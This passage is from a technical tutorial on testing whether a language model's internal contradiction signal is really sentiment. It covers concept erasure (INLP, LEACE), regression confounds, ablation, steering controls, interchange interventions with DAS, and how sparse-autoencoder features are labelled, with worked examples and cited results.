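Part of that remainder probably comes from differences in wording. But it also varied systematically with tone and audience, so the model represents the difference between good and bad news slightly differently in formal and casual texts. Removing the shared direction makes the average representations of positive and negative texts equal across all tones combined, but a probe trained only on formal texts could still partly tell them apart. Testers should therefore estimate the sentiment direction on texts like those in the test, and may need to remove a few directions instead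 of one. In Du and colleagues' data, two directions captured at least 90% of the variation between the four tones or the four audiences.

Sentiment also shows up in directions that researchers fitted for another purpose. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) found directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two Qwen2.5 models. A probe given only a tweet's eight emotion scores classified its sentiment correctly 88.66% of the time in one model and 90.70% in the other.

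### Projecting out one direction

If v is a direction of length 1, we can remove it from the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Afterwards, h′ · v is zero for every text. Choosing the direction v is harder. Using the weights of a good sentiment probe can fail, as a small example shows. Let *s* be +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and let *n* be some other property, unrelated to sentiment. Suppose the activations are two numbers, (*s* + *n*, *n*).

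A probe can recover *s* perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves (n + s/2, n + s/2), which still contains *s*. The average positive and negative activations differ only in the first number, so we could project out (1, 0) instead. That leaves (0, n), which contains no sentiment. The table shows a positive and a negative text with n = 2, and includes a third method, LEACE, which we will come to below:

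| | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| After removing the probe's direction | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| After removing the difference between the averages | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| After LEACE | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with the leftover information by repeating the first method. In *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), one trains a linear classifier for the unwanted property, projects out its weights w, trains a new classifier on the result, and continues until no classifier beats guessing. For a property with two values, each round multiplies the activations by

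P = I − wwᵀ / |w|²

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word vectors that encoded gender stereotypes. The accuracy of a linear classifier for male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

Each round can also remove useful information. In our example, the first round leaves two equal numbers, so the second classifier's weights point along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves (0, 0), so *n* is gone along with *s*. If *n* had been information about contradiction, a tester would wrongly conclude that the original probe had relied on sentiment.

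The risk is greater when sentiment and contradiction are correlated in the training data, because a sentiment classifier may then give some weight to contradiction. Kumar and colleagues proved this for max-margin classifiers.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two classes' averages. The single projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

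### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages are what matters. The following statements are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can predict the property better than one that ignores the activations (under the usual "convex" measures of error).
- The average activations are the same for every value of the property.
- Every activation has zero covariance with the property.

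A removal method therefore has to make the averages equal, and for linear classifiers that is enough. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For a single sentiment score, its formula is

h′ = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here μ is the average of the activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and d lists each activation's covariance with sentiment. The fraction is an estimate of the text's sentiment from its activations, and the formula subtracts that estimate along d. In our example, the fraction is the first number minus the second, which is exactly *s*. Subtracting it from the first number gives (n, n), so both numbers keep their information about *n*.

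*MidSteer* (2026) shows that LEACE reduces to simple projection when the activations average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other. On real activations, the two methods differ. LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. LEACE can handle continuous sentiment ratings too, though its guarantee then covers only predictions scored by squared error.

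For our test, the choice between LEACE and projecting out the difference between the averages often makes no difference. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proved that if two projections remove the same subspace, a linear probe retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either. This fits the table, where *n* is readable from both (0, n) and (n, n). The choice matters if the probe's training penalises large weights, or if we put the changed activations back into the model to test its output.

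### What a non-linear probe can recover

All of these guarantees cover only linear probes on the data used to fit the removal. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to descriptions of faces produced by four image models. A linear probe fitted to the same images had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554 and non-linear probes reached 0.863 to 0.903.

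After removing sentiment, testers should train a linear probe for the relation, because a non-linear probe may succeed by detecting the sentiment that remains.

Removing the sentiment of each sentence in a pair may not remove the clash of tone between them, which is the suspected proxy for contradiction. In balanced data, the clash is uncorrelated with the sentiment of either sentence, so a model that represents it separately will still do so after both sentiments are removed. Testers need to remove the clash itself.

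### Regressing out measured sentiment

Instead of looking for a direction, testers can have people rate the sentiment of each sentence and use regression to subtract whatever the ratings predict. For a pair of sentences with ratings s₁ and s₂, they fit

h = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃|s₁ − s₂| + r

by least squares, separately for every activation, and train the probe on the residuals r. They should fit the coefficients on the training pairs and apply them unchanged to the test pairs. Neuroscientists do the same when they decode brain scans, for instance in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*.

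On the training data, the residuals have zero covariance with the ratings, so this method has the same guarantee as LEACE. But the guarantee covers only the ratings. If they have a correlation of 0.9 with the sentiment that the model represents, 19% of that sentiment's variance (1 − 0.9²) stays in the residuals. The method also needs ratings for every test pair, whereas LEACE estimates sentiment from the activations.

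Regressing a property out of the features can even add information about it. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case by regressing out the label itself. This should have made the label harder to predict, but on data about bank customers, the AUROC of a simple decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features to remove any information about the label, the AUROC still rose from 0.48 to 0.99.

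Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.3 in one group and 0.4 in the other. After subtracting each group's average, its values are −0.3 and 0.7 in the first group and −0.4 and 0.6 in the second. Both groups now average 0, but a decision tree can identify the group from any single value. Activations rarely take so few values, but Hamdan and colleagues also found leaks in continuous features with unusual distributions. Linear models didn't benefit from the leaks, which is another reason to keep the final probe linear. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled activations is a useful check, though it can miss some leaks.

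### When sentiment and the label are correlated

Removal works best where we need it least, in data where sentiment and the relation are nearly independent. To see why, let *c* be +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise, and let *k* be +1 if the tones clash and −1 if they match. Suppose both values of each are equally common, the correlation between *c* and *k* is ρ, and the activations are

h = c g + k v

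where g is the direction for contradiction and v the direction for the clash. Regressing h on *k* gives the coefficient v + ρg, because contradiction partly follows the clash. Subtracting it leaves

h − k (v + ρg) = (c − ρk) g

The clash direction v is gone, but so is part of the contradiction signal. The share of the label's variance that remains is 1 − ρ²:

| Correlation between clash and label | Conflict items among 400 pairs | Label variance left after removal |
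|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the signal on agreeing items shrinks to 0.2 times its original size, and the signal on conflict items grows to 1.8 times. At 1.0, *c* and *k* are the same number, so no signal is left, however well the model represents contradiction.

He and colleagues derived how removing sentiment affects AUROC, assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width and that removal doesn't change the ranking among items with the same tone pattern. For example, a detector that ignores tone might have an AUROC of 0.90 in data with a correlation of 0.8. After removal, its AUROC for comparing clashing contradictions with matching non-contradictions is Φ(0.2 × 1.28), or about 0.60, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(1.28) = 0.90. These comparisons make up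 81% of the total, so the overall AUROC drops to about 0.66. A tester might wrongly conclude that the detector had relied on sentiment.

Under these assumptions, the stratified AUROC, which compares only items with the same tone pattern, would stay at 0.90. Testers can also estimate the clash direction separately among contradictions and non-contradictions. Within each label, *c* is constant, so the covariance between h and *k* is (1 − ρ²) v, which does not depend on g. Ravfogel and colleagues used a similar refinement, training each round's classifier on examples with a single label of the main task.

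He and colleagues tested a version of LEACE that works within labels on hospital X-rays. The label was a collapsed lung, and the property to remove was the chest tube that doctors often insert to treat one. A linear probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.907 before removal, 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.865 after the new version. The new version leaves chest tubes partly predictable, because patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have one. He and colleagues proved that if the label and the property are correlated and a linear probe can still predict the label, some linear information about the property must remain, either overall or within a label.

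The within-label estimate depends entirely on how much the property varies within each label. Only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit the removal showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is few for activations with 768 dimensions. At a correlation of 1.0, the property does not vary within a label, so the estimate cannot be made.

### A perfect probe that fell to chance

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 reasoning tasks, split equally between deductive, inductive and abductive (finding the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

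All the deductive tasks came from the LogiQA 2.0 data set, all the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and all the abductive ones from αNLI. Because the data set and the type of reasoning divide the tasks identically, a probe trained to identify the data set necessarily scored 100% too. Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the activations on the data set, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

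The first result undermines the 100%. The probe may have detected deduction, or it may have detected the wording and layout of LogiQA, and we can't tell which from these tasks. But the fall to chance adds no evidence. Regressing out the data set means subtracting each data set's average activations, which here are also the averages for each type of reasoning. Suppose one of the model's activations were 5 for every deductive task and 0 for every other task, a perfect marker of deduction. The LogiQA average would be 5 and the others 0, so after subtraction the marker would be 0 for every task. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear probe can't beat chance when the averages are equal, so this probe would fall to chance whatever the model represents.

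Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. That would remove less, but it would leave the other differences between the data sets. When they compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe was still almost perfect.

They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. With 750 tasks, though, 42.5% is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, so the reasoning did differ somewhat between the data sets. We again cannot tell whether it differed in kind or only in topic.

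The other was a steering test. Sahoo and colleagues added the difference between two types' average activations to the model's activations while it worked on at most 15 tasks it had previously got wrong. Accuracy rose to 40.0%, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well (p = 6/21 = 0.286). With 15 tasks, the standard error on 40% is about 13 points, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Even a significant result would have been inconclusive, because the two types came from different data sets and the direction between their averages also reflects differences between those data sets.

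The study therefore shows that the perfect score is not evidence that the model has separate types of reasoning, though the model may still have them.

### When only new data can help

If the proxy and the label are perfectly correlated, no method of removal can separate them, and more of the same data won't help. Someone has to write or find conflict items. For Sahoo and colleagues' question, these would be tasks of all three types in the same format and on the same subjects, and for contradiction, pairs like the warm and cool rooms.

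When there are some conflict items but not many, it is often better to select data than to adjust the activations. At a correlation of 0.8, a set of 400 pairs contains 40 conflict items. If half of them are contradictions, a tester can combine them with 40 agreeing items, also half contradictions, to get a crossed test set without changing the activations. But the standard error on the conflict items would be about 8 percentage points near 50% accuracy, and 80 pairs are far too few to train a probe on thousands of activations. At a correlation of 0.9, there would be only 20 conflict items, and writing more would probably take less effort than interpreting the results without them.

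New pairs can remove a correlation that comes from how people collected the data, but not one that is part of the concept. Insults, for example, are negative by definition.

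## Changing the representation to see whether the model uses it

Removing sentiment from the activations and training a new probe shows what else they contain. To test whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations during a run and see whether the model's answer changes.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that shows why the two questions can have different answers. It takes a number x, stores it in three units as

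h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which is x again. A probe can read x perfectly from the first unit, but the network never uses that unit, because its weight in the output is zero. The third unit carries the signal. The second is 0 for every input, although it would change the output if something set it to another value.

Researchers mostly make one of three changes to the activations. Here v is a direction of length 1:

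| Intervention | New activations | Does the output... |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h · v) v | get worse without this information? |
| Steering | h + αv | shift as expected after a push of size α? |
| Swap | h + (v · h_source − v · h) v | change as if the input had another input's value? |

Ablating, swapping and steering all correctly show that the network uses the third unit but not the first. Ablating or swapping the second unit has no effect, because it is always 0, but steering it by α changes the output by 2α. Steering can therefore change the output along a direction that the network never normally uses.

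### Ablation can leave the information behind

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed erasing a property from a model's representations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, it erased part-of-speech information and looked at the effect on word prediction. It found that a probe can easily detect a property that the model doesn't use for its main task.

The study erased each property with iterative nullspace projection, which removes one direction after another. Many researchers remove only the single direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this is too little. Suppose the activations hold two copies of a label y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses although the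 information is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and a tester may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y.

Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three tasks: deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s (parity), tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe trained after the ablation came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. But on the bracket task, the same ablation reduced one model's accuracy by almost a third. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by at most 4.9%, which suggests the models hardly used the information.

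Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe beat chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone, and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. The losses below are shares of each model's advantage over guessing:

| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
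| Rearrangement, transformer | 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

On parity and rearrangement, the loss in performance was between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, so most of these models depended on the erased directions. The last row shows why the random control is necessary, since removing 100 arbitrary directions also removes most of that model's performance. In one of the four Mamba runs on parity, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to guessing, but the model's performance didn't drop. Either that model didn't depend on the information the probe had detected at that layer, or it used a non-linear trace of it that the erasure had missed.

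Erasure was often incomplete in larger, pretrained models, where only 4 of 16 erasures brought the probe down to chance. Removing 256 directions still reduced the advantage on parity by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with 1% to 2% for random directions. Probe accuracy and sensitivity to ablation also peaked at different layers. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe was most accurate at layer 11, while ablating one direction did the most damage at layer 7.

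After ablating sentiment, a tester should train a new sentiment probe on the altered representations to check that the erasure was complete before drawing conclusions from the model's answers. Even complete erasure can mislead if sentiment and contradiction are correlated in the data, because it may also remove some of the contradiction signal.

### Steering needs other directions for comparison

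A large enough push in almost any direction can change a model's output. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, took more care than most to rule this out. They computed a valence direction by subtracting a model's average activations for passages about unpleasant states, such as dread, from those for pleasant states, such as relief. Each model then processed 12 descriptions of two invented places, such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0". They steered the model along this direction only during the descriptions of one zone, then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same with and without steering, so only the stored activations differed. In one session, positive steering raised the log-odds of choosing the steered zone from 1.78 to 3.53, which multiplies the odds by almost six.

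The controls for valence were 24 random directions and three directions for unrelated concepts: indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow. All pushes had the same length, and the concept directions were almost at right angles to valence. In the five models with a clear valence effect, the concept directions had smaller effects than valence. Some of them shifted the choice the same way whether the push was positive or negative, which suggests that the models were less likely to choose any zone whose activations had been disturbed.

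Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would avoid, and combined the answers to both questions. On this combined measure, valence had a larger effect than any random direction in all seven models. If valence were itself a random direction, it would have a 4% chance of ranking first among the 25 directions in any one model.

Pushing both ways separates the meaning of a direction from the general disturbance. If E(+) and E(−) are the changes in log-odds after equal pushes in opposite directions, then

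- effect of the direction's meaning: [E(+) − E(−)] / 2
- effect of any push: [E(+) + E(−)] / 2

Berg and Kaiser, for example, checked their concept directions by asking Gemma 3 27B whether its surroundings were indoor or outdoor while steering it. Steering towards "indoor" lowered the log-odds of "indoor" by 6.13, and steering towards "outdoor" lowered them by 10.34. The average of the two changes, about −8.2, is the general effect, and half the difference between them, about 2.1, is the effect of the meaning. Someone who steered only towards "outdoor" would have attributed the whole 10.34 drop to the direction's meaning.

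A supposed contradiction direction should pass the same tests, with a sentiment direction of equal length among the controls. If steering along the sentiment direction changes the model's judgement of contradiction just as much, the steering result isn't evidence that the supposed contradiction direction represents contradiction rather than sentiment.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

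A swap takes its new value from a real input, so nobody has to choose how much to change the representation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced this *interchange intervention* for NLI in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Their dataset, MoNLI, contains 2,678 pairs that differ in one word, such as "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers". The first sentence entails the second. Without the "not", the second entails the first instead, because flowers are plants but not all plants are flowers.

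BERT trained on SNLI got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, so it was treating negated pairs as if the "not" weren't there. After further training on negated pairs, it scored 90.0% on ones with new words. Geiger and colleagues then asked whether it had learned a simple rule: work out which of the two words is more general, and reverse the answer if there is a "not".

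Probes could read the relation between the words at 34 of the 36 places tested, which is little evidence of where the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues chose one place, the changed word of the hypothesis at the third layer, and swapped its activations between every pair of examples, about 7 million times. If these activations carry the word relation, a swap between examples with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged, and a swap between examples with opposite relations should reverse it. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which every swap had the predicted effect. Random effects would almost never produce a group larger than 20. Still, the largest group is under 4% of the collection and contains only 13 of its 69 more specific words, so the evidence covers a small range of meanings.

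These swaps also moved everything else stored at that place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns what part of the activations to move:

h̃ = h_b + BBᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b are the activations for the *base*, the input whose answer we watch, and h_s those for the *source*, which supplies the new value. The columns of B are k unit vectors at right angles to one another. Bᵀ measures how far the source differs from the base along these directions, and B turns the result back into a change in the activations. Everything outside the *subspace* spanned by these directions stays as it was in the base. Training adjusts only B, until the model's answers after a swap match a hypothesis's predictions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural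 networks* (2025) describes DAS as a swap in transformed coordinates, with some reserved for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

DAS can find a subspace that seems to represent a relation but actually consists of separate representations of the words. *Finding Alignments* found a perfect match for entailment between words, then showed that the subspace could be split into parts that represented the individual words. A subspace for contradiction might likewise store "lovely" and "dreadful" separately.

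### A model of negation: matching events and comparing polarity

In November 2026, Doan and colleagues used DAS to study how language models handle negation in NLI. Their *polarity composition hypothesis* has two parts. The model checks whether an assumption and a claim describe the same event (m = 1 if they do, 0 if not). It also compares their grammatical polarities, p_a for the assumption and p_c for the claim, each +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The *relative polarity* is

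ρ = p_a × p_c

and the product m × ρ gives the answer: +1 means the claim must be true, −1 that it must be false, and 0 that it is undetermined.

| Assumption | Claim | m | ρ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA. | John visited PlaceA. | 1 | +1 | true |
| John did not visit PlaceA. | John did not visit PlaceA. | 1 | +1 | true |
| John visited PlaceA. | John did not visit PlaceA. | 1 | −1 | false |
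| John did not visit PlaceA. | John visited PlaceA. | 1 | −1 | false |
| John did not visit PlaceA. | John visited PlaceB. | 0 | −1 | undetermined |

The models' answers fit this rule. On the four matching combinations, Qwen3-8B was right essentially every time and Phi-4 Mini 93% of the time. When there were three assumptions, negating the relevant one moved Qwen3-8B's preference 37 times as much as negating a distractor, and Phi-4 Mini's 15 times as much.

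A model could give these answers without computing m and ρ internally. Doan and colleagues therefore trained a separate subspace of 64 directions for each of the four variables and measured how often a swap led to the predicted answer.

#### One swap by hand

Take the first row of the table as the base and the second as the source. The answer to both is "true". In simplified form, suppose the activations hold the assumption's polarity, the claim's polarity and some unrelated number:

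- base: h_b = (1, 1, 0.4)
- source: h_s = (−1, −1, 0.9)

To move only the claim's polarity, let B be the single direction (0, 1, 0). Then Bᵀ(h_s − h_b) = −2, and

h̃ = (1, 1, 0.4) + (0, −2, 0) = (1, −1, 0.4)

After the swap, the rest of the model receives an affirmative assumption and a negated claim, so ρ is −1 and the answer should become "false". The swap can't have copied this answer, because neither input produces it.

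But moving the assumption's polarity would also have given "false". Telling the variables apart takes several sources. With the same base, these are the answers that each kind of subspace would produce:

| Assumption and claim in the source | Claim's polarity moves | Assumption's polarity moves | Relative polarity moves | Source's answer is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visited / did not visit | false | true | false | false |
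| did not visit / did not visit | false | false | true | true |
| did not visit / visited | true | false | false | false |

The first three columns all differ, but the last two are identical, so these controls can't distinguish relative polarity from a finished decision between "true" and "false". Doan and colleagues acknowledge this.

One control could rule out copying for event matching. The base's polarities agree, but it has no matching assumption, so its answer is "undetermined". The source has a match, and its answer is "false". Moving only m from the source to the base should produce "true", which is neither input's own answer.

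#### The worst control counts

Doan and colleagues report each subspace's accuracy on its worst control because an average can hide failures. For example, a subspace that is supposed to carry the claim's polarity might really copy the source's answer. In the mixture of examples used to train the claim-polarity subspace, 60% change only the claim's polarity, and in another 10% neither input has a match. Copying gives the predicted answer on all of these, so the subspace would average 70% despite scoring 0% on the other controls.

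These are the best worst-control accuracies at the claim's last word and at the position where the model answers:

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 77.0% | 52.4% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Assumption's polarity | 68.3% | 41.7% | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Relative polarity | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Event matching | 88.4% | 68.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |

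The separate polarities are clearest at the claim and fade by the answer, as we would expect if the model combines them in between. Relative polarity stays near 100%, but by the answer it may just be the model's decision.

To check that the model relies on these subspaces, Doan and colleagues replaced their contents with those from randomly chosen examples. This lowered accuracy by 35 to 64 percentage points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size. At Qwen3-8B's answer position, the drop was 37.5 points even for the "claim's polarity" subspace, which scored only 13.3% on its worst control. The model evidently uses that subspace for something other than the claim's polarity.

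#### Where the swaps stop working

Swapping the relative-polarity subspace transfers ρ only between inputs of the same kind. When both the source and target had a matching assumption, swapping in the opposite ρ reversed Qwen3-8B's answer 99.9% of the time, and swapping in the same ρ preserved it 98% of the time. When the source had no match, swapping in the opposite ρ still reversed the answer 99.9% of the time, but swapping in the same ρ preserved it only 11% of the time at the claim and 0.1% at the answer. The swap usually reversed the answer regardless of which ρ it was meant to transfer, so testing only opposite values would have made the transfer look nearly perfect.

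Doan and colleagues started from prompts with no match and moved in m from one source and ρ from another. Qwen3-8B then gave the predicted "true" or "false" in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with at most 3% when they moved only m or only ρ. The two subspaces clearly interact. But the ρ values came from sources without a match, so the experiment doesn't show that the model multiplies m by a ρ that means the same thing in every context.

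The subspace learned from "did not" transferred better to other wordings. It worked at least 98% of the time with "never", "failed to" and three other forms, so it doesn't just detect the word "not". On 620 natural examples from MNLI, moving the opposite ρ at the answer position reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 91% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Phi-4 Mini. The same change at the claim's last word reversed it in only 41% and 62% of cases. These examples were also selected to fit the true/false pattern in the table above.

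The hypothesis covers only simple sentences. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the subjects differ, so m is 0 and the predicted answer is "undetermined".

### When the right answer loses inside the model

*How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026) also investigated why models often register a negation and still answer wrongly. It used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "frog" is a tempting wrong answer, and studied the model's *attention*, the part of each layer that moves information between word positions.

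In Llama-3.1-8B, the "not" can be read from the representation at the negated word by layer 4. Around layer 14, attention passes a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not a gas", this representation promotes words like "solid". A language model used as a judge found that in over 80% of the prompts, at least one of nine layers had a word fitting the negated phrase among the ten it promoted most. In over 30%, the same layers suppressed words related to the negated concept. The criterion is lenient, but the results suggest that the model mostly builds a new concept and only partly suppresses the old one.

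Attention in later layers then brings back the tempting answer. The researchers blocked it from some layer onward by letting each word attend only to itself and the start of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and by 8 to 21 points across six models. These gains are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that worked best in each model.

Building "solid" from "not a gas" is a different process from comparing two polarities, but the tasks also differ, since "did not visit PlaceA" has no obvious positive counterpart like "solid". A contradiction probe may correctly detect a relation in the middle layers that the model does not use in its answer.

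### Swaps that open an unused pathway

A swap can change the output in exactly the predicted way without touching the information that the model normally uses. The tiny network at the start of this section shows how. Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) gives

h̃ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. But the third unit, which carries the signal, still holds 1. The direction combines the first unit, which varies with x but has no effect, with the second, which has an effect but never varies. The difference in the first sets off the second.

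Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone. The model should name Mary as the recipient, and it does so partly by tracking which name came first. They used DAS to look for a direction for this order in two places: inside one component of layer 8, and in the *residual stream*, the running total to which all components add their output. The numbers show how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference was gone:

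| What they swapped | Inside the component | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping activations along the direction inside the component changes the output, but the effect mostly disappears when the part of the direction that can't influence the output is removed. Swapping the component's whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. Makelov and colleagues could even find an effective direction inside the component after replacing its weights with random numbers.

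Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the swaps. They have a point about the tiny network, since Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its coordinates makes the "illusory" direction carry the signal and turns the other two into the disconnected and unused ones. The comparison in the table is useful whoever is right about the definition. If a small swap works and a swap of everything at the same place doesn't, the small swap is poor evidence about what the model normally does there.

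### Swapping only the sentiment

Doan and colleagues' controls don't cover sentiment, because their sentences hardly vary in it. A control for sentiment would move only the representation of the clash in tone from one pair of sentences to another, then check that the model's judgement of contradiction stays the same.

An unchanged judgement could also mean that the swap transferred no information. For each pair, testers therefore need to ask "Can both sentences be true?" and "Do both sentences have the same tone?" If the question comes after the sentences and the model reads from left to right, the activations at the second sentence's full stop are the same for both questions, so testers can use the same swap for both.

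Suppose we have trained one subspace for the clash of tone and another for contradiction. Take as the base "The room was delightfully warm all night" with "The room was wonderfully toasty all night", which agree in both content and tone. The source pairs the same warm room with "The room was miserably cold all night", which clashes in both. A model that judges contradiction by its logic should answer as follows:

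| What the swap moves | "Can both be true?" | "Same tone?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes |
| Clash of tone | yes | **no** |
| Contradiction | **no** | yes |
| A random subspace of the same size | yes | yes |
| Everything at that position | **no** | **no** |

If the model judges contradiction by tone, both answers in the second row become "no". The last row is a check that the position contains the information.

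The bases should be agreeing items that the model gets right, so that after the tone swap, tone and relation call for different answers, as in a conflict item. Using the warm and cool rooms as the base would show little, because introducing a clash of tone would only push the model further toward "no", which is already the right answer.

Testers should report the worst cell of this table for swaps in both directions, into contradictory pairs and into compatible ones. They should also record the log-odds, because a swap can shift them without changing the model's answer. Even if none of 200 tone swaps changes the answer, the true rate of changed answers could be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

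If a tone swap changes the judgement, it may also have transferred information about contradiction contained in the tone subspace. A second source sentence can test for this. "The room was miserably stuffy all night" clashes in tone with the description of the warm room but doesn't contradict it, so swapping in its tone can't transfer a contradiction. If the swap still makes the model answer that the warm room can't also have been toasty, the model is probably relying on tone.

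## Checking the description given to a feature

With probes and swaps, the researcher starts from a relation and looks for it in the activations. A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network that Bondielli and colleagues probed, works the other way round. It splits the activations into thousands of *features*, and someone then has to work out what each one detects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

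f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D f + b_D

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here h is the list of activations, f is the much longer list of feature values, and ĥ is an approximation of h built from the features. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and a feature *fires* when its value is above zero. The loss L penalises poor approximations and every feature that fires, so only a few fire on any one text. A *transcoder* is a similar network that approximates the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input.

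A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description. Suppose a feature responds only to a clash of tone, and the texts are the 400 pairs in which sentiment agrees with the relation 80% of the time. Of the 200 clashing pairs, 160 are contradictions, so about eight of the ten strongest examples will be contradictions. A reader could easily label the feature "contradiction" and dismiss the exceptions as noise. Complaints can cause the same mistake, because guests often contrast what the hotel promised with what they got.

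The penalty on firing may also favour simple cues. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a simplified model in which the autoencoder already has the right directions. The penalty then shrinks every value by λ/2 and sets values smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is 0.4, a cue with a value of 1 along a single direction keeps 0.8, while a signal of the same total length, spread over 100 directions with 0.1 in each, disappears. Contradictions take many forms, such as mismatched numbers, negations and opposites, but an unpleasant tone may be much the same in all of them, so the penalty may favour a feature that detects the tone.

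There are four checks on a description:

1. Read texts on which the feature fires weakly or not at all, as well as the strongest examples.
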